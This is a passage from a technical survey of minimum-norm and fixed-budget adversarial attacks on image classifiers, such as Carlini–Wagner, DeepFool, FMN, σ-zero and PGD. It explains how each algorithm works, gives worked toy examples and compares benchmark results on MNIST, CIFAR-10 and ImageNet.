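Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel lies between 0 and 1. Setting u = 0 gives mid-grey, and u = 2 gives 0.98. The search can then use any optimiser without enforcing the limits separately. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size for each variable, because it matched the quality of two simpler methods in fewer steps.

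The original paper's figures suggest that the tanh trick, now a hallmark of the attack, matters little. With the logit shortfall, clipping the pixels after every step gave a mean distance of 3.41 for random targets, slightly better than the 3.47 with tanh.

**The search for c.** In the example, with class 2 as the target, the best perturbation length grows as 2.5c, as it did with the plain squared penalty, until it reaches the minimum of 0.2 at c = 0.08. It stays at 0.2 for every larger c because the reward does not increase beyond that length.

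In a neural network, too large a c can lengthen the perturbation, because the first steps go in whichever direction reduces the shortfall fastest, regardless of distance, and may reach a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with longer perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, trying a smaller value after a success and a larger one after a failure. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best that any c gave, and in 98% it was within 30%.

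The descent also starts from several random points to reduce the risk of a poor local minimum. These points come from a ball around the original image whose radius is the size of the smallest successful perturbation found so far.

### Asking for a firmer error with κ

Carlini and Wagner added one parameter, κ, to control how firm the error must be. The loss becomes

max(−M(t, x + δ), −κ)

so the reward continues past the tie until the target leads by κ. With κ = 0 this is the original attack. With κ = 1 in the example, the length stops growing at 0.4 instead of 0.2, when c reaches 0.16.

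The attack still minimises distance, but an error counts as a success only if the margin is at least κ. The binary search over c has to use this definition too. At c = 0.1 in the example, the input is 0.25 from the origin and is classified as label 2 with a margin of only 0.25. A search that checked only the label would keep lowering c and return to the boundary, undoing the effect of κ.

Like any margin, κ has no fixed scale. Carlini and Wagner varied it from 0 to 40, mainly to produce adversarial examples that would also fool other networks.

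### Changes for ℓ0 and ℓ∞

Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of changed pixels, because a pixel counts fully however slightly it changes. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack uses the ℓ2 attack to decide which pixels to leave alone:

1. Run the ℓ2 attack with every pixel free to change.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of the loss there. This estimates how much the change contributed to the error.
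3. Restore the pixel that contributed least to its original value and freeze it.
4. Run the ℓ2 attack on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution, and repeat until it fails.

The attack returns the last successful perturbation. When it froze the pixel with the smallest change, without considering the gradient, its perturbations altered 1.5 times as many pixels. The earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues instead started with no altered pixels and added them. Neither attack guarantees the smallest set of altered pixels, since an early choice of pixel can turn out to be a poor one.

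The ℓ∞ norm is awkward because it registers only the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the penalty pulls back the first and ignores the second. The next step may reverse their positions, and the search can swing between the two indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a sum over all pixels that exceed a threshold τ:

c · loss + Σ max(|δ_i| − τ, 0)

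The printed formula lacks the absolute value, without which darkening a pixel would incur no penalty. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack keeps every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from the previous solution. At this rate, reaching a typical MNIST distance of 0.16 takes about 17 reductions.

### The original comparisons

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran DeepFool and the L-BFGS attack on a laptop and compared them on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They measured each perturbation by dividing its ℓ2 norm by that of the image.

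| Network | DeepFool: relative size | Time per image | L-BFGS: relative size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.11 s | 0.25 | over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.05 s | 0.12 | over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 1.1 s | 0.024 | over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.22 s | 0.039 | over 7 s |

DeepFool needed fewer than three iterations on average. Its perturbations were only a little smaller than those of L-BFGS, so its main advantage was speed. This speed made it practical on ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, where perturbations with a norm of about 0.2% to 0.3% of the image's norm fooled two well-known networks.

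"DeepFool: A Simple and Accurate Method to Fool Deep Neural Networks" also compares DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the loss gradient. Its perturbations were roughly four to five times as large as DeepFool's on small images and more than ten times as large on ImageNet. The comparison favors DeepFool because the fast gradient sign method used one step size for the whole dataset, large enough to fool 90% of images, instead of the smallest that worked on each image.

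A year later, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples much closer to the original images than DeepFool's. They ran their attack against each wrong class in turn and kept the closest result. Both their attack and DeepFool succeeded on every image.

| Mean ℓ2 distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

DeepFool's perturbations were 1.6 times as long on MNIST and five times as long on CIFAR-10. A tester who relied on DeepFool would have overestimated the CIFAR-10 network's robustness by a factor of five.

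Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack reached randomly chosen targets by changing 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. The better of two versions of Papernot and colleagues' attack needed 45 and 58, and it could not run on ImageNet because it examines every pair of pixels at each step. The advantage was small in ℓ∞. For the closest wrong class on CIFAR-10, repeated gradient-sign steps reached a mean distance of 0.0078, against 0.0092 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, an exception to their claim that their attacks were never worse than earlier ones.

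### The defeat of defensive distillation

The attack became famous for a result on defensive distillation, a defence proposed by a group led by Nicolas Papernot. The defence trains two networks of the same shape. The first learns from ordinary labels, with its logits divided by a temperature T before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The second learns to reproduce those probabilities, also at temperature T, but is then used with T = 1. The defence had apparently cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

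Carlini and Wagner found that defensive distillation had blocked the attacks mostly by making their gradient calculations fail numerically. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. In their experiments, the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the division is removed after training, the softmax gives the predicted class a probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other probabilities to zero, along with the gradient.

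The same thing happens in the three-class example if we multiply every logit by 100. At the origin, the runner-up's probability drops to about 2 × 10⁻²², yet class 2 is still only 0.2 away. The L-BFGS attack and DeepFool, run on the softmax outputs, failed because they had no gradient to follow. L-BFGS worked once the logits were again divided by T. The fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

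Their own attack works on logits, and its search over c adjusts to the scale of the logits. It succeeded on every image in all three norms. For random targets, the mean ℓ2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that distillation added almost no value, which somewhat understates the increase of about 80% on CIFAR-10. Even so, a perturbation of length 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by fewer than three of its 255 levels.

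The temperature results are more damaging to the defence. The original work reported that attacks on MNIST succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Under the stronger attack, temperature was almost uncorrelated with distance (−0.05). Raising the temperature had made the older attacks fail more often without moving the decision boundary further away.

### What the outer search costs

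To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of Adam for each, which makes 200,000 steps for one image and one target. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the attack takes 400,000 passes, or 3.6 million to target all nine wrong classes of a CIFAR-10 image. Random restarts multiply this total, as do the repeated runs in the ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions, although starting each of these runs from the previous solution saves much of the work.

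Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, so a tester could often run the inner loop for a tenth as many steps. Carlini and Wagner say that no attack took more than a few minutes per image, but that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

DeepFool has no outer search. The computation it requires grows with the number of classes, because each iteration computes a gradient for every class it considers. Three iterations take about 30 backward passes with ten classes and would take about 3,000 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which is why the CleverHans version lets the user limit the number of classes.

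### Where the two attacks rank now

In their benchmark, Cinà and colleagues gave every attack at most 2,000 passes per image. A full Carlini–Wagner run uses 200 times as many, so they had to reduce that attack's default number of steps. They scored each attack from 0 to 100, where 100 means that for every image it matched the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the benchmark. The ℓ2 scores below are for five CIFAR-10 networks. The benchmark covers several implementations of each attack.

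| Network | Top attack | Carlini–Wagner, best version | Carlini–Wagner, worst version | DeepFool, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.9 | 96.0 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 60.3 | 44.0 | 58.0 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 98.0 | 95.2 | 44.8 | 27.1 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 95.8 | 79.0 | 58.0 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial training with augmented data | 98.4 | 95.5 | 68.8 | 50.0 |

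Even on this reduced budget, a good implementation of Carlini–Wagner comes within about three points of the leading attack on three of the networks. But no single implementation is best on every network, and the choice of software can matter more than the choice of algorithm. The strongest implementation averages about 82 over the five networks, compared with 93 for the leading attack. In ℓ∞, Carlini–Wagner is among the five worst attacks.

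Two versions of DeepFool are among the five worst attacks in ℓ2. On the network that obscures its gradients, one of them changed the label of every image but scored only 0.9, because its perturbations were far longer than necessary. More computation would not help much, since DeepFool stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. On the undefended network, that version used about 160 of its 2,000 passes.

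A 2024 survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, similarly describes DeepFool as fast but suboptimal and Carlini–Wagner as very accurate but computationally demanding. It also lists SuperDeepFool, a 2024 extension of DeepFool that adds projection steps to find much smaller perturbations with similarly little computation. Scionis and colleagues include neither of the older attacks among the seven solvers from which they build their 2026 ensembles, and do not say why. However, one of the seven uses DeepFool's central idea, a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, to choose its starting budget.

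## Finding the smallest perturbation with a moving budget

Searching for the weight c makes the Carlini–Wagner attack slow, and no single value works well for a whole dataset. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2019), ran the attack on MNIST and found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000.

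The attack removes c and instead keeps a budget that it changes at every step. The budget shrinks if the network mislabels the current point and grows if the label is still correct. One run therefore replaces a separate run for each value of c. A budget is also easier to enforce than misclassification. The attack can bring a perturbation down to an ℓ2 length of 0.2 by rescaling it, but no simple formula moves an input to the nearest point with a wrong label.

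### Separating direction from length: DDN

The attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), works only in ℓ2. It starts at the original image with a budget ε of 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current point and rescale it to length 1.
2. Add α times this direction to the perturbation.
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the network mislabelled the current point, or by 1 + γ if it did not.
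4. Rescale the new perturbation to length ε exactly.
5. Clip every pixel to the valid range and round it to one of 256 levels.

DDN uses the gradient only to set the perturbation's direction and the label only to determine whether to lengthen or shorten it. It returns the shortest perturbation that caused an error. In a targeted run, it reverses the sign of the gradient and counts only the target label as a success.

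The value of γ comes from the image format. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image moves one value by one level, a length of 1/255. Because of rounding, the budget only has to fall below 1.5/255. The budget starts at 1 and can fall this far in K steps if (1 − γ)^K is below 1.5/255. For K = 100, this requires a γ of about 0.05.

On MNIST, the full Carlini–Wagner attack reached a median ℓ2 distance of 1.41 after about 54,000 gradient computations, while DDN reached 1.45 after 100. On CIFAR-10, DDN's median after 100 steps was 0.133, lower than Carlini–Wagner's 0.145. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs took DDN under ten minutes and Carlini–Wagner over 35 hours. DeepFool had a lower median on ImageNet than either attack (0.27, against 0.32 for DDN), but it failed on 1.5% of the images.

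### FMN line by line

DDN always sets the perturbation's norm to exactly ε before clipping. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, argue that this hampers the search in norms other than ℓ2, especially those that favour few changes. Their Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) allows any perturbation within the budget and works in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

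FMN follows a margin instead of the cross-entropy. For an indiscriminate attack, let L be the margin of the true class, M(y, x + δ), so that L is negative when the network is wrong. FMN starts with δ = 0 and repeats these steps K times:

1. Compute L and g = −∇L, the direction in which L falls fastest.
2. Update the budget ε. If the attack has not yet found any error, set ε = ‖δ‖ + L/‖g‖*, where ‖g‖* is the dual norm of g. If it has found one but the current label is correct, multiply ε by 1 + γ. If the current label is wrong, save δ if it is the smallest success so far, then set ε to (1 − γ)ε or the size of the best δ, whichever is smaller.
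3. Take a gradient step by adding α·g/‖g‖₂ to δ.
4. Project δ onto the set of perturbations with size at most ε.
5. Clip the pixels to the valid range.

The first formula for ε adds DeepFool's distance estimate to the size of the current perturbation, which lets the attack cover most of the distance to the boundary in a few steps. Once FMN has found an error, the boundary is probably close, so small percentage changes to the budget are enough.

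The projection depends on the norm. In ℓ2, FMN scales δ down to length ε if it is longer than that. In ℓ∞, it clips each component of δ to the range [−ε, ε]. In ℓ0, it keeps the ε components with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. The ℓ1 projection requires a short algorithm.

Both γ and α shrink during the run, following a cosine curve. For γ, the value at step k is

γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ_0 − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)).

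The value of γ starts near γ_0, passes the midpoint between γ_0 and γ_K halfway through, and ends at γ_K. Large early changes to the budget help the attack explore, and small late ones stop it from swinging back and forth across the boundary.

For a targeted run, L becomes −M(t, x + δ), the negated margin of the target class t. L is negative exactly when the network predicts t, and g points in the direction that raises the target's margin fastest. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. The published listing applies the sign change only to the gradient. An implementation that does not also apply it to the tests on L will treat every success as a failure.

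### Both attacks on a straight boundary

We reuse the earlier three-class example without class 3. The boundary with class 2 is 0.2 from the origin in ℓ2, and the margin of class 2 at distance r along the shortest path is 5r − 1. The table shows the first five steps of each attack, with γ fixed at 0.05 and gradient steps long enough to use the whole budget.

| Step | DDN budget | Margin of class 2 | FMN budget | Margin of class 2 |
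|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | 4.25 | 0.2000 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 3.99 | 0.1900 | −0.050 |
| 3 | 0.948 | 3.74 | 0.1995 | −0.003 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 3.50 | 0.2095 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.855 | 3.28 | 0.1990 | −0.005 |

DDN shrinks its budget by 5% a step until step 33, when it succeeds at 0.2034. The next budget, 0.1932, is too small. From then on DDN alternately grows and shrinks the budget, and each pair of changes multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. The successful lengths therefore fall by 0.25% at a time, reaching 0.2004 at step 45.

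FMN's estimate is exact for a straight boundary, so it finds the smallest perturbation at step 1. The table counts the tie as a success, although FMN's own test does not; in practice, rounding usually breaks ties. Most of DDN's delay comes from its starting budget, which is five times too large here.

On a curved boundary, the moving budget corrects a bad estimate of the distance. In the earlier example with the margin 1 − x², DeepFool overshot the boundary and stopped. FMN makes the same first jump of 0.75 but then keeps shrinking its budget by 5% at a time. The boundary is 0.5 away, so FMN still succeeds after seven reductions, at 0.524, and falls just short after the eighth, at 0.498.

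The moving budget does not correct a wrong direction. With class 3 restored, indiscriminate FMN follows the runner-up class to (0.5, 0) and stays near that point, because shrinking the budget never turns it towards class 2. DDN uses cross-entropy, so it moves towards class 2 and settles at a distance of about 0.201. FMN also finds the perturbation of size 0.2 if the tester makes class 2 the target.

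### How much FMN improved on earlier solvers

Pintor and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, using four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows median distances at 1,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 network that Rony's group trained on DDN's adversarial examples. In each cell, the first figure uses the best of 10 to 16 runs for each image, and the second uses the same settings for every image.

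| Norm | FAB | Brendel–Bethge | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | – | 13 / 32 | – | – | 14 / 16 |
| ℓ1 | 8.79 / 20.48 | 8.62 / 17.13 | – | – | 8.26 / 9.52 |
| ℓ2 | 0.94 / 1.06 | 0.91 / 1.10 | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.025 / 0.029 | 0.024 / 0.029 | – | – | 0.024 / 0.024 |

When the tester tunes each solver to each image, the solvers find perturbations of nearly the same size. The sizes differ much more when all images share the same settings, so FMN's main advantage on this network is that it needs less tuning. On an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the median ℓ1 perturbation size with shared settings was 4.2 for FMN, 50 for Brendel–Bethge and 226 for FAB.

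FMN did worse than DDN on an MNIST network with a certified defence. Even with tuning for each image, its median ℓ2 perturbation was 0.94, against 0.79 for DDN. Pintor and colleagues suggest that flat regions and noisy gradients around the original images hinder FMN's first steps.

### Moving along the boundary: FAB and Brendel–Bethge

Like DeepFool, Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) approximates the decision boundary linearly at every step, but it also uses that approximation to move back towards the original image.

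Suppose FAB has reached (0, −0.4) in the two-class example, which is in class 2 and 0.4 from the original input at the origin. The boundary point nearest to this iterate is (0.072, −0.304), which is 0.312 from the origin. The boundary point nearest to the original input is (−0.12, −0.16), which is 0.2 from the origin. FAB moves to a weighted average of these two projections. If the second has a weight of 10%, the average is about (0.053, −0.290), which is still on the boundary but 0.294 from the origin. A slight overshoot then moves the point across the boundary. Repeating these steps brings it closer to the true minimum.

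Because FAB relies on the linear approximation throughout, a misleading gradient can ruin the whole search. In the *AttackBench* results of Cinà and colleagues, the original FAB code scored only 1.4 out of 100 in ℓ2 on the network that obscures its gradients, about as low as DeepFool. The original FMN code, which uses the linear estimate only until its first success, scored 83.7.

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts on the other side of the boundary, from an input that the network already mislabels, often a picture of something else. It runs ten steps of binary search between that input and the original to find a point near the boundary. It then moves along the boundary, solving a small optimisation problem at each step to find the best update within a fixed radius.

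In the two-class example, suppose the walk begins on the boundary at (−0.5, 0.125), which is 0.515 from the origin. With a radius of 0.1, the first four steps reduce the distance to 0.425, 0.340, 0.266 and 0.214, and the fifth reaches 0.2. The attack needs no weight c or estimate of the distance, but it does need a suitable starting input, and each step is slow. In targeted ℓ0 runs on one CIFAR-10 network, Pintor and colleagues measured about 100 milliseconds per query, compared with 26 for FMN.

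### Adjusting the price during the run: ALMA and PDPGD

Two other solvers go back to putting a price on failure, as Carlini and Wagner did, but adjust that price as they go. The principle comes from Lagrange multipliers. In the two-class example, the attacker wants the smallest r for which the shortfall, 1 − 5r, is zero or less. The Lagrangian is

r² + λ(1 − 5r),

where λ is the price of each unit of shortfall. As before, the best length is r = 2.5λ.

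λ starts at 0 and, after each step, increases by 0.04 times the remaining shortfall. It goes from 0 to 0.04, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.075, while the length r goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875. Each step halves the remaining error, so λ approaches 0.08 and r approaches 0.2. If the perturbation became too long, the shortfall would be negative and λ would fall. On a neural network, the attacker cannot solve for the best δ at each λ and takes a gradient step instead.

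ALMA, the Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks, adds a further penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall. Unlike the earlier penalised form, this version has a single best length even with the plain norm r. For example, when λ is 0.2, the best length is exactly 0.2.

Matyasko and Chau's Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent (PDPGD) also updates the perturbation and the Lagrange multiplier together. It reduces the norm through a proximal step, which suits norms that are not smooth. For ℓ1, this step shrinks every change by a fixed amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.05, changes of 0.30, −0.08 and 0.02 become 0.25, −0.03 and 0. Ordinary gradient descent would tend to push the smallest change back and forth across zero without ever removing it. A simpler variant, PDGD, omits the proximal step and works in ℓ2.

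### A smooth count of changed coordinates: σ-zero

For ℓ0, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count of changed coordinates with the sum

Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 in this sum, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, a change of 0.01 as 0.09, and no change as 0. The smooth count therefore has a slope that gradient descent can use to remove small changes.

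The attack minimises the sum of a loss and this count, with the count divided by the number of coordinates. While the predicted label is correct, the loss is the true class's margin plus 1. Once the predicted label is wrong, the loss is zero and only the count remains, so the attack needs no weight to balance the two.

Minimizing the smooth count alone leaves many tiny changes in place, so after each gradient step σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly when the network mislabels the current point and falls when it doesn't. These adjustments shrink along with the gradient step. A higher threshold leaves fewer changed coordinates, so τ serves the same purpose as the budget in FMN.

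The researchers gave each attack up to 1,000 steps and counted each colour value separately, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. These are the median numbers of changed coordinates on four networks:

| Network | σ-zero | Brendel–Bethge, adversarial start | FMN | PDPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 11 | 16 | 26 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks | 32 | 34 | 52 | 75 |
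| ImageNet, no defence | 5 | 7 | 12 | – |
| ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 23 | 31 | 58 | – |

Brendel–Bethge comes close to σ-zero on some networks but is far slower. On the undefended ImageNet network, it took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 for σ-zero. When it wasn't given an adversarial starting point, it succeeded on only 15% of images for the first network in the table, because it often failed to find one itself.

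### Tuning FMN automatically: HO-FMN

FMN still has settings to choose, and its default loss may not suit every network. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds it from interchangeable parts. The tester can choose from three losses, three optimisers and two ways of reducing the step size, which give 12 usable combinations. *HO-FMN* also drops the initial distance estimate, because it could need an extra gradient computation and made little difference to the final result in preliminary tests.

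For each combination, HO-FMN uses Bayesian optimisation to search for the numerical settings that give the smallest median distance. It tries 32 groups of settings on a batch of 128 images. It spreads the first eight widely, then fits a statistical model that predicts the median distance for untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. It uses the remaining 24 trials on settings where the predicted distance is small or the prediction is uncertain.

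Mura and colleagues tested HO-FMN in ℓ∞ on nine CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks, all adversarially trained. On the images used for tuning, the best combination for each CIFAR-10 network reached a median distance between 0.044 and 0.052, or about 11 to 13 of the 255 brightness levels. For the ImageNet networks, the medians were 0.012 to 0.016.

They then compared the attacks on 1,000 separate images per dataset. At the standard budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best of the top three combinations left robust accuracy 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points lower than the original FMN did. It also beat APGD, a leading fixed-budget attack, on seven of the nine networks, though often by less than a point. Choosing the best of three after seeing the test results slightly favours HO-FMN. On ImageNet, they reported only the top combination, which beat both attacks on all three networks.

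The most successful combination on CIFAR-10 kept the original FMN's plain gradient descent and cosine schedule but divided the margin by a difference between logits. This removes the effect of the logits' scale, so the same step sizes work on more networks.

One FMN run on 128 images took about 7.5 seconds, while tuning one combination took 263 seconds, mostly because tuning runs the attack 32 times. The statistical model adds 0.7 seconds per trial, and this is the overhead the researchers call acceptable.

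They also compared the tuned attack with APGD repeated at five budgets to search for the smallest one that works. Excluding tuning, the tuned attack took about 5 seconds per batch and APGD about 18 to 20, with nearly equal medians of 0.053 and 0.054. At these speeds, a tester would need to attack roughly 2,500 images before the time saved matched the time spent tuning even one combination.

### Giving APGD a moving budget: APGDmin

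Repeatedly running a fixed-budget attack to find the smallest successful budget wastes much of each run. Scionis and colleagues introduced APGDmin in 2026 to avoid this. It keeps APGD's gradient updates but adjusts the budget separately for each image within a single run. It works in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

APGDmin adjusts the budget as FMN does. The budget starts from the linear estimate of the distance, then shrinks towards the best perturbation after a success and grows after a failure, by amounts that decrease over time. When the budget changes, the step size changes in proportion, so cutting the budget from 0.20 to 0.19 also shortens the steps by 5%. At certain checkpoints, APGDmin halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example it has found.

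In ℓ1, APGDmin can also use budget that FMN loses to clipping. Suppose a pixel with the value 0.9 receives the whole budget of 0.3. FMN projects first and then clips to the valid range, so the pixel rises by only 0.1 and the other 0.2 is lost. APGDmin enforces the budget and the valid range together, so it can use the remaining 0.2 on other pixels.

### Which solver does best in each norm

In 2024, Cinà and colleagues ranked solvers individually. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues studied how best to divide 12,000 passes among seven solvers, including APGDmin. Their procedure repeatedly gave passes to whichever solver improved the combined result most per pass.

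| Norm | Best single solver on CIFAR-10, 2024 | Division of 12,000 passes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | APGDmin 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, level | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; APGDmin 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, targeted version | APGDmin 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

A solver's share depends on how much it adds to the others, so a solver with a large share may not be the best on its own. DDN was available for the ℓ2 combination but received no share, although it tied for first in the individual ranking.

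In ℓ0, both results favour σ-zero, so a tester who can run only one solver should choose it. APGDmin is a sensible first choice in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. APGD was already strong in both norms when it needed an outer search over budgets, and APGDmin received most of the passes in both.

Choosing an ℓ2 solver is harder because the best one depends on the network. In the 2024 benchmark, ALMA tied for first on the undefended network and led on the one that combined adversarial training with augmented data, scoring over 98 on both, but it scored 38 on the network that obscures its gradients. DDN's best implementation scored at least 83 on all five networks, so it is the safer choice for a single ℓ2 run on an unfamiliar network.

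## Finding the most confident error within a fixed budget

To find the most confident error for a two-class detector, Biggio and colleagues used plain gradient descent. Each round takes a step of fixed length in the direction in which the score g(x) falls fastest. If the new point is outside the budget, the attack moves it back to the edge, and it stops once g(x) has almost stopped changing. (Their printed stopping test lacks an absolute value, so any step that lowers the score would end the search.)

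Melis and colleagues extended the method to many classes by replacing the score with the margin. Their update is

x ← Π(x + r·η·∇M(k, x))

where η is the step size and Π moves a point back inside the budget and the valid range. An indiscriminate attack uses the true class as k and r = −1, and a targeted attack uses the target as k and r = +1.

An attack that follows only the score can move an input into a region that contained no training data, where the score means little. Biggio and colleagues added a term that draws inputs towards known legitimate ones. This reduces the risk, but the attacker may then need more changes to reach the same score.

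### One step: the fast gradient sign method

If the loss is linear in the input, a single step solves the ℓ∞ problem exactly. Let g be the gradient of the loss L at x, so that

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ.

An ℓ∞ budget lets each coordinate of δ take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other coordinates do. The best choice for coordinate i is therefore ε if g_i is positive and −ε if it is negative:

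δ = ε · sign(g)

The loss rises by ε times the ℓ1 norm of g. The argument still holds when pixels must stay within the valid range, because a pixel that can't change by the full ε changes as much as the range allows.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one forward and one backward pass. In the three-class example, an FGSM step on the logit of class 2 with ε = 0.2 moves the input from the origin to (−0.2, −0.2) and raises f2 from −1 to 0.4.

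The formula also shows why tiny changes to the pixels can have a large effect on the score. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score moves by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 3.9, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression because this two-class model is linear and its loss always rises as the score of the true class falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% at ε = 0.25. On the full MNIST test set, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits at the same budget, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

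Later measurements contradict that explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the linear pieces along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The two images were on different pieces, and the network was markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. FGSM can still cause many errors without that linearity, but its step is no longer the best one.

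A one-coordinate example shows how FGSM can fail. Suppose the true class's margin is (x − 0.2)² − 0.01, the input starts at 0 and the budget is 0.4. The margin starts at 0.03 and falls as x increases from 0, so FGSM moves the full 0.4 in that direction. This skips the errors between 0.1 and 0.3 and ends at a point where the margin is 0.03 again.

### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard fixed-budget attack. In ℓ∞ it works as follows:

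1. Start from the original input or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient, where α is the step size.
4. Project: clip every coordinate to within ε of its original value and to the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In the one-coordinate example, PGD with a step of 0.1 reaches x = 0.2 on its second step. The margin there is −0.01, the lowest value within the budget. In the three-class example, with class 2 as the target, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, PGD reaches (−0.2, −0.2) in four steps, and the projection cancels every later step.

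Sign steps suit an ℓ∞ budget. For an ℓ2 budget, PGD rescales the gradient to length 1 and multiplies it by α, because a sign step would use too much of its length on pixels that hardly matter. Suppose one entry of the gradient is 1 and 99 others are 0.01. Per unit of ℓ2 length, a sign step then gains only a fifth as much as a step along the gradient. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) compared targeted attacks on ImageNet with the total amount of perturbation held equal, and found that repeated sign steps needed the most iterations. Their smaller gain per unit of length may help explain this result.

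The usual targeted version, described in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), replaces the true label in the loss with the target t and minimises the loss instead of maximising it, so step 3 subtracts the sign. Both changes are necessary, because changing only the label drives the input away from the target, while changing only the sign makes the network more confident in the right answer.

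Random starts let PGD explore different parts of the permitted region. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The loss levelled off after a small number of steps, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. But the end points were far apart, at about the distance expected between random points. From these results they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better solutions than PGD.

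That conjecture held only roughly, even for their own networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that a stronger gradient attack lowered the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from the published 47.0% to 44.3%. A random search that used no gradients lowered the MNIST network's robust accuracy from the published 89.6% to 88.6%. Similar results from many restarts show that the search is consistent, but restarts that use the same loss and step rule can all have the same weakness.

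### Letting progress set the step size: APGD

A badly chosen step size can make PGD fail. With a fixed step of 0.35, the search in the one-coordinate example jumps from 0 to 0.35 and back indefinitely. The margin alternates between 0.03 and about 0.013, so the search never finds an error.

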